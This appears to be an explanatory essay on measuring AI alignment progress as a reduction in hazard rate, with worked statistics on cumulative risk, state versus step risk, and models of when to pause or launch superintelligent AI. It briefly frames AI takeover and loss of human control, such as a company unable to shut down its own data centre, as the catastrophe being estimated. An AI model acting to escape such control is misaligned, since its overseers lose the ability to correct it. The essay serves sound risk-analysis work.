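# Can alignment progress be tracked as a rate of risk reduction over time?

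## What a rate of risk reduction would measure

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and testing. Many people in the field do alignment research largely to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

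It is hard to tell how well alignment research is going, though the effort spent on it can be roughly counted. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 forum essay that relies on chatbots for its calculations, estimates the total since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, and its author guesses that 10 to 20 percent of the work is done. Neither figure measures how much risk has been removed. A field that has done a fifth of its work could have removed most of the risk or almost none of it.

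People who design model architectures know they have made progress when perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, goes down. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that alignment researchers, by contrast, do not know "how to tell if it's working". The essay proposes a remedy for one part of the field, which is to build tools for AI agents that search test models for hidden faults and to count how often the agents succeed. A reader objected in the comments that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Even if that objection fails, the agents' success rate does not directly measure risk.

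Some proposals for regulation would require a numerical estimate of the danger. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes having outside assessors estimate the risk from each leading company and letting the government cap it, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month. No such figure exists yet. The group notes that a risk report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, contains no quantitative estimate. But if there were monthly estimates, it would be natural to ask how fast safety research was reducing the risk.

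### Hazard, cumulative hazard and exposure

Statisticians call a risk of this kind a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Over a very short interval dt, the probability of catastrophe is about λ(t)dt. Adding the rate up over a longer period gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ λ(t) dt

If the cumulative hazard over a period is H, the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, defines H as minus the natural logarithm of the survival probability, so either can be calculated from the other.

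The exponential arises because the hazard is defined "given that it has not happened yet". In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard lasting a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, but the probability of losing control during the year is slightly lower, because control can be permanently lost only once. If the year is treated as twelve separate draws, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^12, or 0.886, which leaves a risk of 11.4 percent. With ever shorter intervals at the same hazard rate, the survival probability approaches e^(−0.12), or 0.887, which leaves a risk of 11.3 percent.

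The difference between H and the probability matters mainly for large risks. H has no upper limit, and Clark and colleagues suggest reading it as the number of events to expect if the event could repeat. A probability of 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for an AI takeover if development runs at full speed, corresponds to an H of ln 4, about 1.39. Halving the hazard throughout would halve H to 0.69 but cut the probability by only a third, to 50 percent. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, warn that readers of medical trials often confuse the two reductions. In one of their hypothetical trials, a treatment halves a yearly hazard of 5 percent, but after five years the treated patients' risk is 53 percent of the untreated patients' risk. That figure rises further above 50 percent with longer follow-up or more frequent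 events.

A rate also needs a denominator, called the exposure, which is the amount of time, use or number of steps over which the risk is counted. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives a toy example in which researchers follow six smokers and six non-smokers for up to a year. One person in each group dies, so the risk is one in six for both, but the smoker dies after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. Each group also loses one member to follow-up at six months, so the smokers contribute 5 person-years of observation and the non-smokers 5.5. The death rates are therefore 0.20 and 0.18 per person-year. Aviation measures exposure in flight-hours. The AI Futures Project notes that US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. For AI the obvious unit is the month, but the danger in a month may differ depending on whether a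 company runs ten thousand copies of a model or ten million.

### Five quantities under one name

Suppose someone says that safety research "reduced AI risk by 20 percent last year". To see what that could mean, imagine two assessments, a year apart, of a dangerous period that has not yet begun. In the first, the assessor expects a hazard of 0.10 a year for three years. In the second, the expected hazard is down to 0.08 a year, but the assessor now thinks the danger will last five years. The assessor also believes that without the year's research the hazard would have been 0.12 over those five years. "Risk reduction per year" could then refer to any of these:

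| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the hazard rate | The rate at two dates | 0.02 a year |
| Proportional fall in the hazard rate | The same two rates, as a share of the earlier one | 20 percent |
| Fall in the probability that catastrophe ever happens | The total over the whole dangerous period | None: it rises from 26 to 33 percent |
| Fall in a forecast | What one person believes at two dates | Depends on whom one asks |
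| Difference made by the work | The world with the work and the same world without it | 12 percentage points, from 45 to 33 percent |

Absolute and proportional falls are the easiest to confuse, since people express both in percent. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that "a 20% reduction" can mean a proportional drop, from 10 percent to 8, or an absolute one, from 30 percent to 10. The same proportional cut also produces a larger absolute fall when the initial risk is higher. In a second invented trial by Dumas and Stensrud, a drug halves the yearly hazard for everyone. Five-year survival rises by 5.8 percentage points for patients whose hazard started at 2.5 percent a year, and by 14.9 points for those who started at 7.5 percent.

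Economists who model AI risk tend to measure its reduction in proportions, because they assume that a safety method found today will also protect later, more dangerous models. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a value fitted to the AI Futures Project's guesses. These cuts multiply, so twelve of them leave about 36 percent of the hazard, even though the percentages add up to 99.6. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures safety knowledge in logarithms so that the cuts can be added. A further log 2 of knowledge halves every later hazard.

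Neither kind of fall settles whether people are safer over the whole period. In the example H goes from 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 to 5 × 0.08 = 0.40, and so the total risk rises from 26 to 33 percent even though every single year is safer. Just to break even, the hazard would have had to drop to 0.06, a cut of 40 percent. (The sum assumes that risk accrues with time. Risk that comes with each new model would not grow merely because the calendar stretched.)

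Total risk can also fall while the hazard rate rises. If the hazard rises to 0.12 a year but the period shortens to two years, the total falls to 21 percent. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) plot the hazard rate against time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. They show that faster technological progress can raise the curve for a while and still shrink the area, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. People living through the change might well think their chances had worsened. The result depends on the hazard falling toward zero fast enough to keep the area finite. If it does not, catastrophe eventually comes, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that, though a permanent speed-up can sometimes make the area finite and survival possible.

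Thorstad, however, prefers to track the risk in each period rather than the total, because people alive now can do little about the risk in distant centuries, and a seemingly small change in the total can require an enormous cut in the risk per century. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk per century must be of the order of one in a million. Many writers who share a concern for the far future put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. The objection to tracking the total is much weaker for a danger that lasts a few years, because the same companies and governments will live through all of it. It becomes somewhat stronger if the danger continues after the most capable systems arrive, and Gan's main scenario simply assumes that the danger stops then.

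A forecast of risk can change even when the risk does not. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The danger itself probably didn't shrink about sevenfold that month. Dalrymple had found current models better aligned than he anticipated, and if his new estimate is right, much of the drop corrected an earlier overestimate.

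*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports a rise from 3.38 percent a year earlier in P(doom), slang for the probability that AI ruins humanity. Most of that rise came from a change of method, as the writer acknowledges. Under the new method, the previous year's raw estimate of 37.5 percent becomes about 15.5 percent, so new evidence accounts for roughly two of the fourteen percentage points.

The forecast probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date can fall as time passes, even if nothing has become safer. At a steady hazard of 0.10 a year, the chance of catastrophe within five years is 39 percent. After two years without one, the chance for the remaining three is 26 percent. Safety work can also leave a forecast unchanged, because a forecaster who already expected the work has no reason to lower the number when it arrives on schedule.

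Safety research can greatly reduce the hazard relative to what it would otherwise have been, even while the hazard itself gets much worse. In Gan's scenario, at full speed, the hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month at the start of the dangerous period to 1.20 a month at the end, eighteen months later. (A monthly rate can exceed 1; held constant, a rate of 1.20 would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.) This rise of some 250 times comes from the growing capability of the models. Without any safety research, the final rate would have been 5.6 a month. The research therefore removed nearly four fifths of the final hazard, though anyone tracking only the hazard would have seen it get much worse.

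*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a milder version of this picture, based on intuition rather than data. Its author thinks that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes, and works on steepening what the essay calls the "alignment line". Even if that line got steeper every year, the hazard could still rise.

### What a usable measure needs

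Any of these quantities needs a defined event. Clark and colleagues ask that every cancer study state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes, and preferably use an end-point that nobody can misclassify. Death is a good end-point by this standard, but loss of control over AI is much less so, since it would probably happen in many steps. The AI Futures Project offers some early markers, such as the moment when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and some late ones, such as a billion deaths. The late markers are clear but may come well after governments have lost the power to step in. The early ones would be more useful, but they are vaguer, and the group expects them to be harder to agree on. Until assessors choose a common event, their estimates will not refer to the same thing. Dalrymple's estimate, for instance, is a probability of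 extinction, which is a narrower event than loss of control.

The total risk a cap allows depends on the unit of exposure. The proposed cap of 1 percent a month applies to each company, so the total can exceed the 11 percent a year worked out above. If three companies are at the limit and their risks simply add, the hazard is 3 percent a month, H for the year is 0.36 and the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent. A fourth company at the limit would raise that probability to 38 percent, even if none of the companies had become more dangerous.

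A measure also needs a baseline that states what the figure is being compared with and what assumptions lie behind it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7 percent, given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. That is within Dalrymple's range of 5 to 8 percent, but Dalrymple's range, as Transformer reports it, assumes no further progress on alignment. Plotting the two on one chart would therefore compare estimates made under very different assumptions about safety work.

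Someone also has to work out what caused a change in the hazard. It might fall because alignment methods improved, because a government slowed development, because a company withdrew a bad model, or because language models turned out to be easier to steer than people had feared. The last is plausible. *How hard a problem is alignment* reports less worry than half a decade ago, and credits the properties of language models along with the progress in aligning them. Gan's equations have separate terms for the danger of the models and the protection from research, so the effect of each can be calculated exactly. In practice the two effects are mixed together, and "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard".

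## Risk that builds up over time and risk that comes with each step

A cap of 1 percent a month measures risk by the month, which suits some risks better than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accrue for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, from step risks, which come with the move to a new situation. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, uses asteroids to illustrate state risk. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. With a step risk, the length of the transition generally doesn't affect the total risk. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

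AI probably carries both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, the state hazard is the danger of having an AI system of a given capability in use, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Pausing development stops the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues because existing systems keep running.

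The philosopher Toby Ord uses the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020) to ask where most of the danger lies. According to the EA Forum entry's summary, he argues that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks tend to be step risks. Human-made risks are the much larger group, so most of the danger should come from moving to new situations. This inference is fairly loose, because nuclear weapons are human-made but the risk of nuclear war has accrued every year since countries built them. In an interview with Ord, Andy Fitch described state risks as "needing to be met as fast as possible" and step risks as needing to be managed sustainably, which is hard to apply to a technology that carries both.

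### Adding up by capability instead of by month

Suppose a company runs a model for six months at a hazard of 0.01 a month. It then moves to a stronger model, a step that adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard, and runs that one for six months at 0.03 a month. The cumulative hazard can be added up by month or by model. By model, it is 0.06 for running the weaker model, 0.10 for the step and 0.18 for running the stronger one. The total is 0.34, which gives a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. If the company runs each model for twice as long, the 0.06 and the 0.18 double but the 0.10 doesn't. The cumulative hazard becomes 0.58 and the chance of catastrophe 44 percent.

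The general version works the same way. Let F be the capability of the best model, h(F) the state hazard per month at that capability, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Leave safety research aside for the moment. The hazard rate is h(F) plus k(F) times the pace of development, dF/dt, so over the whole period

H = ∫ [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] dt

Development passes each level of capability once, and crossing a small stretch dF takes a time dt equal to dF divided by the pace. Substituting this for dt turns a sum over months into a sum over levels of capability:

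H = ∫ [h(F) ÷ pace] dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The step term no longer depends on the pace, because halving the pace halves the step hazard per month but doubles the number of months. The state term still depends on the pace, and it doubles when the pace is halved. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same change of variables for technology as a whole.

Slowing down can therefore raise total risk even while it lowers the monthly hazard at every stage of development. In Gan's scenario, H at full speed is 1.39, half from state hazard and half from step hazard. If the labs take twice as long over every stretch of capability and learn nothing about safety in the extra time, the monthly state hazard at each level stays the same and the monthly step hazard halves, so the combined rate falls by a quarter. Anyone comparing hazard rates at each milestone would report an improvement. But state hazard's contribution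 to H doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 87.5 percent.

A monthly cap on risk has a related weakness. Gan considers a cap of 0.0492 a month for all companies combined and allows up to 30 months for development. The cap alone guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77 percent, which is no better than the 75 percent at full speed with no cap. The policies Gan simulates keep the probability far lower because they stay well under the cap for most of the period.

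The risk added by slowing down also depends on when the extra months come. One of the rules Gan tests limits the share of compute (processing power) that goes to capability research, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The increase is modest because compute keeps growing, so by Gan's formula about eleven of the twelve extra months come before capability is halfway to its final level, when the models are less dangerous. Another rule makes labs do their research with a model 21 months out of date. That delays development mostly at the end, when state hazard is highest, and raises the probability by 16.8 points.

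A pause can lower risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the labs then get through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H while the labs wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises risk overall. These results assume that a unit of capability carries the same step hazard however fast the labs gain it. People who worry about a "compute overhang", in which unused computing power leads to a sudden jump in capability once a pause ends, have reason to doubt this assumption.

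### When haste makes the steps riskier

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard proportional to the pace of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The time needed to cross a given stretch of technology is proportional to one over the pace, so the total hazard over that stretch is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ − 1. If development goes twice as fast and policy stays the same, the results are:

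| ζ | Hazard rate | Total hazard over the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 (step risk that ignores speed) | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadrupled | Doubled |

Faster development therefore raises the total risk only if ζ is greater than 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides, this means that "experiments" are riskier when run concurrently than in sequence. This could easily be true of AI if, for example, one team of evaluators had to examine three new models in the same month. When ζ is exactly 1, the model is like the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette", in which every new technology is a pull of the trigger and the total risk doesn't depend on how quickly the pulls follow one another.

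If there is some state risk and ζ is above 1, there is a safest pace. Suppose that ζ for the step hazard is 2, and that at today's pace a stretch of development carries a state hazard of 0.1 and a step hazard of 0.4, for a total of 0.5. At half the pace, the state hazard rises to 0.2 and the step hazard falls to 0.2, for a total of 0.4. At a quarter of the pace, the state hazard is 0.4 and the step hazard is 0.1, so the total is back at 0.5.

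The risk-minimising growth rate can be positive and still slower than the current rate, as it is in the example. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, overlooks this possibility. It quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, according to which the risk-minimising rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that caution belongs in steering and reinforcement, "not in braking". Trammell and Aschenbrenner write only that the safest rate "is typically positive and may easily be high".

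Their stronger argument for speed is that policy reacts. In their model, a planner trades consumption against safety, and a society that faces more danger gives up more consumption to reduce it. Once society has started making this sacrifice, a brief acceleration raises step risk only if ζ is greater than 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β measures how strongly the hazard responds to restraint, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2 or less, as is standard in macroeconomics, and one further mild assumption holds, ζ never reaches that threshold.

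This result holds only if governments respond roughly as the planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge work by Shulman and Thornley (2024) arguing that the actual response is far from optimal. The result also requires safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is one such measure because it can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. AI safety seems to include both kinds of measure. A better training method may apply to many models, while evaluators have to test each model separately.

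The case for speed is weakest when dangerous technology accelerates but protection does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor for safety measures, which shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows more slowly than linearly, the total hazard over time is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows faster than linearly, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This resembles the common worry that AI capability will speed up while safety research does not.

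### Early danger and late danger

Two dangerous periods can have the same total risk and average hazard but call for very different responses. Take two ten-year paths, each with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.693. On the even path, the hazard is the same every year. On the front-loaded path, 0.6 of the 0.693 falls in year one and the rest is spread over the next nine years. Now suppose safety research halves the hazard.

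| | Even path | Front-loaded path |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in year one | 0.069 | 0.600 |
| Hazard in each later year | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| Total risk without the research | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Total risk if the hazard halves from year two on | 32 percent | 48 percent |
| Total risk if the hazard halves from the start | 29 percent | 29 percent |

From year two on, the research cuts the hazard by 50 percent on both paths. But it removes 18 percentage points of risk on the even path and only 2 on the front-loaded one. If the research were ready a year earlier, it would remove about 2 more points on the even path and 18 more on the front-loaded path.

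The yearly figures on the front-loaded path would also mislead anyone who read them as a record of progress, because the hazard falls by 98 percent between the first and second years with no safety research. AI might follow such a path if most of the danger from a new model came soon after training, before its developers had found its faults. A company could then show a steep decline in hazard after every release, but each new release would return the hazard to its starting level.

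Gan's scenario has the opposite shape: the monthly hazard climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the total falls in roughly the last three of the eighteen months. The average hazard over the period, 0.077 a month, is some sixteen times too high for the first month and almost sixteen times too low for the last. The actual hazard stays below that average for about fourteen months. The danger therefore looks tolerable for most of the period, and the hazard would not exceed even Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 until month 13.1, with less than five months left.

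The late peak has two causes, which a monthly figure combines. Over the scenario, the hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold, even after accounting for the effects of safety research. The pace of development rises 28-fold, because there is about eight times as much compute and because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Multiplied together, these increases raise the monthly hazard about 250-fold. Most of that rise comes from the faster pace of development.

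Under this profile, the calm early months are a poor guide to the total. They contribute about 0.35 to H, so a world that followed the scenario would have a 71 percent chance of reaching the last three months without a catastrophe, and would then face a 65 percent chance of one. Halving the hazard during only those last three months would lower the overall risk from 75 to 58 percent, while halving it during the preceding fifteen months would lower it only to 70 percent.

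Nobody has observed this curve. Gan assumes that the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially and chooses the growth rate so that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. The timing follows from further assumptions about compute and how much AI speeds up AI research. If the most dangerous step came early, for instance when companies first let AI systems run their research, the result would look more like the front-loaded path.

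### Per period or per transition

Thorstad prefers to measure risk per century partly because a small change in total risk can seem easier to achieve than it is. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* begins from Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. If the total covers the whole future, even that tiny reduction could require large cuts in the risk of nearly every century. When risk is stated for each period, anyone who claims a large benefit has to say what happens in the later periods.

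A good reply is that long-run survival requires only some chance of reaching a situation in which the risk stays very low, so every century doesn't have to be made safe separately. Suppose a transition carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and there is a 10 percent chance that surviving it leads to such a situation. Long-run survival then has a probability of at least 8 percent. Lowering the risk of the transition by one point, to 19 percent, adds a tenth of a percentage point, which is 100,000 times the change in Bostrom's example. Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence that the safe situation is possible, but the dispute is then about the 10 percent, which the per-century figures do little to settle.

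A gradual decline in risk would have the same effect, so in principle either method works. Risk per transition is more informative when most of the danger comes with one change and nobody knows when that change will happen. Suppose a transition carries a 20 percent risk, an H of 0.223. If forecasters expect it to be complete in thirty years, the average hazard is 0.0074 a year. If they shorten their forecast to ten years, the yearly hazard triples to 0.022, although the transition is just as dangerous as before. If they later return to thirty years, the yearly hazard falls by two thirds, which looks like progress in safety research.

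For AI, though, the date may well affect the risk of the transition itself. Stephen McAleese (2022) examines this in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* If superintelligent AI arrives later, researchers have more time to work on alignment, which can lower the step risk. But humanity is also exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that an aligned superintelligence could help reduce. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

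In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's existential hazard at about 0.1 percent a year. If all of that came from sources other than AI, a ten-year delay would add roughly 0.01 to H. If the arrival of superintelligence carries a 75 percent risk, the additional research only has to cut the hazard of that step by less than 1 percent to offset this increase. If the step carries a 10 percent risk, the research has to cut its hazard by nearly a tenth.

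According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, he thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, largely because he judges the state risk of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The post also gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has detected an alien civilisation, which suggests that something stops nearly all of them before they spread through space. Runaway AI probably isn't the obstacle, since an AI that colonised the galaxy would be just as visible as its makers. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, other dangers may be much greater than they seem. One commenter replied that the known risks don't look nearly deadly enough, and took this as a sign that the obstacle is behind us.

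If Amodei is right, waiting could add much more risk. If the hazard from other sources were 1 percent a year, ten years of delay would add 0.1 to H. To offset this, research would have to cut the step hazard by about 7 percent if the arrival of superintelligence carried a 75 percent risk, and by about 95 percent if it carried a 10 percent risk.

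## How much risk a month of safety research removes

Delay makes people safer only if safety research lowers the danger enough in the extra time. Several models express this reduction as a rate, such as a 10 percent cut in risk per year. The rate is an assumption in every case, but working through the models shows what we could learn from a measured rate and how much else we would need to know.

### Waiting for a safer launch

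The simplest model has a single dangerous moment, the launch of a superintelligent AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits it to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. The launch either succeeds or ends in extinction, and safety research lowers the launch risk, p, by a fixed share r each year. Until the launch, humanity also runs a background risk b each year from other dangers, which a successful launch would remove. If the launch comes after t years, the chance that humanity comes through both the wait and the launch is

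e^(−bt) × (1 − p), where p = p₀ × e^(−rt)

and p₀ is the launch risk today. Waiting a little longer, by dt, lowers the launch risk by r × p × dt. It also costs b × dt of the chance of success that is left, which is 1 − p. Waiting stops being worthwhile when these are equal, and solving rp = b(1 − p) gives the launch risk to accept:

p* = b ÷ (b + r)

With 10 percent yearly improvement and 0.1 percent yearly background risk, p* is about 1 percent. If the launch risk is still 20 percent, a year of research removes two percentage points of it and adds less than a tenth of a point of background risk. At 1 percent, a year of research removes only a tenth of a point, about as much as the background risk adds, so there is no longer any reason to wait. Reducing the launch risk from 20 percent to 1 percent takes about 30 years. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then 96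 percent, compared with 80 percent for an immediate launch.

The acceptable launch risk depends heavily on b, the annual background risk. A government that puts its own background risk at 1 percent a year, perhaps because it fears a nuclear attack, would accept a launch risk of up to 9 percent. Publishing a technique that cuts launch risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could therefore make things worse if that government then launches before a more patient project has reduced its risk to 1 percent.

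Bostrom asks when to launch for the sake of people alive today, leaving future generations aside. These people have an average of 40 years left, which Bostrom treats as a steady death rate, m₀, of 2.5 percent a year. A successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate, m₁, at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The launch time that gives people the most expected years of life is

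t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a launch risk that starts at 50 percent, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.8 years | 32 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 20 percent | 7.3 years | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
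| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. At 2 percent, a year's research adds only one percentage point to the chance that the launch succeeds. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of the people waiting die, which takes 1.25 points off an average person's 50 percent chance of living to benefit. At 90 percent, nearly all the risk is gone within two years and there is little left to wait for. The longest waits come in between, where research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take years. (If the launch risk is close to certain and research hardly lowers it, Bostrom's answer is never to launch.)

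So neither a high nor a low rate of safety progress is by itself a reason to wait longer. Measuring the rate wouldn't settle when to launch, either. At a rate of 10 percent a year, the acceptable launch risk is 1 percent in Binder's model and 19 percent in Bostrom's. The gap comes almost entirely from the assumed loss from each year of waiting, which is 0.1 percent if only the survival of humanity counts and 2.5 percent if every ordinary death counts. Someone who cares mostly about future generations has good reason to reject the 2.5 percent figure, since ordinary deaths don't end humanity.

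### A rate that changes by phase

Bostrom expects the speed of safety research to vary. Before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over, so progress is moderate. Once the system exists but before its makers deploy it widely, researchers can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for some weeks or months, followed by fast progress for about a year. Once the easy problems are solved, he expects progress to return to roughly its original speed for several years and then become very slow.

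The figures below are invented, but they follow this pattern, starting from a launch risk of 50 percent:

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| First work on the real system | 3 months | 90 percent | 17 percent |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 50 percent | 8 percent |
| Return to the old speed | 3 years | 10 percent | 6 percent |

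Three months of work with the real system remove 44 percent of the remaining risk, a slightly larger share than the previous five years removed. The launch risk falls by an average of 20 percent a year over the whole period, but it doesn't fall at that rate in any single phase. Someone who assumed that the progress of those three months would continue would expect that a year later the launch risk would be under 2 percent, when it would actually be 8 percent.

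Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many of the settings he tries, the best pause lasts months or a few years. The advice depends on the windfall, for which he gives plausible reasons but no data. It also requires that someone can pause at that point, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

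A single rate of safety progress also mixes two benefits of research, which can make a system less dangerous and can help people learn how dangerous it is. In a further version of the model, Bostrom separates them by adding a test each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent risk therefore passes 80 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish them. Repeated failures do reveal a very dangerous system. The best plan in this version is to set conditions for launching instead of a date, but that only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

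### Safety knowledge as a stock

In these timing models, the launch risk falls as the years pass, however much or little research people do in them. Gan instead makes protection depend on a stock of safety knowledge, S, which the lab builds up through research. The hazard rate is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The bracket contains the state hazard and the step hazard, as before, but now for a world with no safety knowledge. The last factor reduces both by the same proportion.

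S is in the logarithmic units described earlier, so adding 0.69 (ln 2) to it halves the hazard and adding 2.30 (ln 10) cuts the hazard to a tenth. These units also separate the effect of more capable models, which raise the bracketed term, from the effect of research, which raises S.

The stock grows at a speed of

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

where σ is the safety yield, the knowledge gained in a month of research at the lab's usual level of effort. That level is 5 percent of the lab's compute. The multiplier y adjusts for the share s that the lab actually spends, and Gan sets it to 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05). Half of the usual learning thus needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns.

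Gan's value for σ is 0.086 a month, so a month of research at the usual effort multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.086), or 0.917, a cut of 8.3 percent. Doubling safety research's share of compute to 10 percent raises the cut only to 9.9 percent, and using all compute for safety research raises it to 21 percent. With no dedicated safety compute, the cut is still 4.2 percent. Anyone estimating how much risk a month of safety research removes therefore has to specify how much research is done in that month.

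The probability of catastrophe falls by less than the hazard does. Suppose a lab pauses for one month at the start of Gan's scenario, does its usual safety research, and then follows its old path. The hazard after the pause is 8.3 percent lower, which takes 0.114 off the cumulative hazard of 1.386. The month of waiting adds back 0.002, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 72 percent. Gan points out that Binder's and Bostrom's models have the same trade-off between the protection gained and the danger of waiting.

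### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Gan derives the yield from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. The project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. To calculate the yield, Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period. Gan assumes that safety research continues at its usual level during the pause while compute stays constant, and that development then follows its original path.

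A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40 percent to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the existing model stays in use. That leaves 0.493 for everything after the pause, so a year of research must have multiplied the later hazard by 0.493 ÷ 1.386, or 0.356. The natural logarithm of 0.356 is −1.033, so the log of the later hazard fell by an average of 0.086 a month over the twelve months.

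Small changes in the second judgment therefore change the yield a great deal. Keeping the 75 percent and redoing Gan's fit with other values gives:

| Judged risk after the pause | Cut in later hazard per month | Minimum time to meet Gan's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 11.0 percent | 14.4 months |
| 40 percent (Gan's value) | 8.3 percent | 17.2 months |
| 50 percent | 5.8 percent | 21.7 months |
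| 60 percent | 3.6 percent | 31.5 months |

The last column gives the shortest time in which research could bring the final model under a fixed ceiling of 0.0492 a month. Gan allows 30 months for development, so the ceiling would be out of reach if the pause left a 60 percent risk, but might be met if it left a 50 percent risk. Few people could defend a ten-point difference between two such guesses.

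The step from a regulatory regime to a pause is just as important, and Gan calls it a modelling assumption. Assessors might lower the risk by keeping dangerous models off the market, without anyone learning much about how to make models safe. The true yield of research would then be lower than the fitted yield, which includes that protection. If instead the whole improvement came from only six months' worth of extra research, the yield would be 15.6 percent a month.

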